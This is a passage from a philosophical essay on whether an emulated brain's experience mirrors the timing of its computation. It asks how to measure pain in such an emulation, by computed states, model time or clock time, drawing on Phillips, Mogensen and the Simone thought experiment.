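Phillips resists this way of separating process from content because he thinks time differs from properties like colour and shape. Experiences aren't red or square, but they do occur in time. When a traffic light changes from amber to red, people can easily say which experience came first, but it makes no sense to ask which experience was redder. A letter can report events in any order because it isn't spread out in time as the events were. Phillips thinks film is a better comparison, because the order and timing of the images within a scene normally match those of the events. He concludes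 that experience has the same temporal structure that its objects appear to have.

This conclusion doesn't support the idea of flicker. Phillips mainly discusses order, relative duration and simultaneity. If his principle also covers continuity, an emulated person to whom a note sounds unbroken has an unbroken experience. Someone who thinks a stepwise computer can't produce an unbroken experience should therefore doubt that the note sounds like anything to that person, rather than predict that it will sound choppy.

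Computers that run at varying speeds pose a bigger difficulty for his principle. Suppose an emulated person hears two knocks, each lasting 0.1 seconds of model time. If the emulation slows down as the Digital Brain does, the first knock might take 6.5 seconds to compute during a quiet period and the second 11.9 seconds during a busy one. The person would judge that they lasted equally long. If the experiences lasted as long as the computing, the second would have been nearly twice as long as the first, and experience would no longer match appearance. Phillips's principle holds for this person only if the structure of experience follows model time.

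There is also some evidence against a strict match in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which a button press and a flash of light, separated by a short delay, can seem closer together than they are, and sometimes seem to happen in reverse order. In *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint*, Viera (2019) argues that temporal experience isn't a single unified thing, and that neither the extensional model nor Lee's kind of atomism holds for all of it. According to the encyclopedia, such cases are a problem only for extensionalists who require an exact match at every timescale.

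*Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* goes further and rejects the idea that an experience of change has an internal structure mirroring the change. The case for separating process from content seems strong at the scale of a timestep, since even Phillips says that experience doesn't inherit temporal details too fine for people to perceive.

The distinction shows that the person need not experience a gap, but their experience could still have gaps. Mogensen points out that consciousness could in principle arise in short bursts separated by unconscious intervals, and nobody would notice, because each burst could present the world as continuous. He considers this a conjecture, for people as well as for other minds. If it were true of an emulated person, it could affect how much pain they feel in a painful hour.

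### Counting computed states

Suppose an emulated person has a toothache for one second of model time. The computer calculates 10,000 states of a brain in pain if each step is 0.1 ms, and 20,000 if each step is 0.05 ms. If each state counted as one unit of pain, halving the step would make the toothache twice as bad, even though the person would notice no difference and behave the same way.

The builder could then relieve 90% of the suffering in the emulation by switching from 0.1 ms to 1 ms steps, as long as the person still functioned normally. With 0.001 ms steps, the same toothache would be 100 times as bad as with 0.1 ms steps. In an event-driven program, the amount of pain would depend on how many events the program processed. These results are implausible enough to count heavily against the view.

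A simple correction is to weight each state by the model time it covers. Then 10,000 states of 0.1 ms and 20,000 states of 0.05 ms both come to one second of pain. The total no longer depends on the step size, just as the distance calculated from a car's speed readings doesn't depend on whether they were taken every second or every half second.

Someone might instead count experiences rather than computed states, using the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's theory of felt duration. As Mogensen explains it, experience comes in frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. If an emulated person's frames last 100 ms, a second of toothache contains 10 of them at either step size, which avoids the absurd result about timesteps.

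Mogensen argues that counting frames is still the wrong way to measure pain. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and such a mind has no frames. We could say it has no countable experiences, infinitely many, or exactly one in each unbroken period of consciousness, but none of these options gives sensible comparisons between minds. On the last option, for example, eight hours of uninterrupted pain would be no worse than one second of it. The same argument applies to counting computed states, since a brain that changes continuously doesn't have a finite number of them.

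Mogensen considers two reasons why more frames might make a pain worse. One is that shorter frames could reveal brief peaks that longer frames average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that spends equal time at intensities of 8 and 2 then has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain with the same average intensity, 5, has a badness of 25. This could matter for frames of different lengths, but it is no reason to count computed states. Neurons already smooth out most changes within 0.1 ms, and a constant pain has no peaks to reveal.

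The other reason depends on unconscious gaps. If each frame brought a burst of pain of fixed length, more frames per second would fill more of the second with pain. With bursts of 20 ms and gaps of 80 ms, closing all the gaps would make the pain five times as bad, and adding more frames could not make it worse. Mogensen knows of no evidence that bursts would keep their length as frames became more frequent. He also notes that, on this account, the pain gets worse because it fills more clock time, not because it feels longer.

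### Faster and slower copies of the same pain

More broadly, Mogensen challenges the belief that how long a pain feels matters more than how long it lasts. Many people think a thought experiment about a woman called Simone supports this belief. Probes record all of Simone's neural activity throughout her life, and after her death, people use the recordings to create digital copies of her. Every copy goes through the same computations and, by assumption, the same experiences, but one copy's life takes less than an hour to run and another's takes decades. Since each life feels the same from the inside, it seems natural to say that each contains the same amount of pleasure and pain.

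Changing the speed of Simone's computer leaves the number of computed states the same. Halving the timestep doubles it, and on the same computer it also roughly doubles the running time. The table separates these effects for one second of model time, starting from an emulation that runs in real time:

| Setting | Computed states | Model time | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms steps | 10,000 | 1 s | 1 s |
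| 0.1 ms steps, computer half as fast | 10,000 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 0.05 ms steps, original computer | 20,000 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 0.05 ms steps, computer twice as fast | 20,000 | 1 s | 1 s |

Someone who measures pain by model time would consider all four runs equally bad. Someone who counts states would consider the two runs with 0.05 ms steps twice as bad as the others. If clock time matters, the two runs that take two seconds are worse, whatever their step size. On that view, the timestep can affect welfare only by making the computer take longer.

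Mogensen rejects the argument from Simone, though he doesn't claim to have proved that felt duration is irrelevant. He considers the view that two lives feel the same from the inside if each moment of one can be paired with a moment of the other so that the person couldn't tell the paired moments apart. Two simple minds with almost no memory could feel exactly the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. Their experiences would count as feeling the same on this view, because each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t of the longer one. Yet the longer pain seems clearly worse, because it is the same at every moment and lasts twice as long.

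The other argument for treating Simone's copies alike is that they carry out the same computation, and abstract models of computation don't specify how long a step takes. Mogensen answers that this omission is a well-known limitation of those models. Experience happens in time, so a theory that leaves time out is presumably incomplete.

His example of the two pains is convincing for a mind that is in pain at every moment of clock time, but it is less clear that it applies to an emulation. With the hour-long steps described earlier, one second of toothache would take about 14 months. If the pain continued throughout, measuring it by clock time would make it as bad as 14 months of toothache. But if the processors finished each step in one second and sat idle for the rest of the hour, it would be hard to say whether the stored numbers amounted to pain during the idle time. If they did not, the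 pain would total 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

So anyone who measures an emulated person's pain by clock time also has to decide which parts of the computer's work, if any, involve pain. Measuring by model time avoids that problem but relies on the intuition about Simone that Mogensen disputes. Neither approach gives a reason to count the states themselves.
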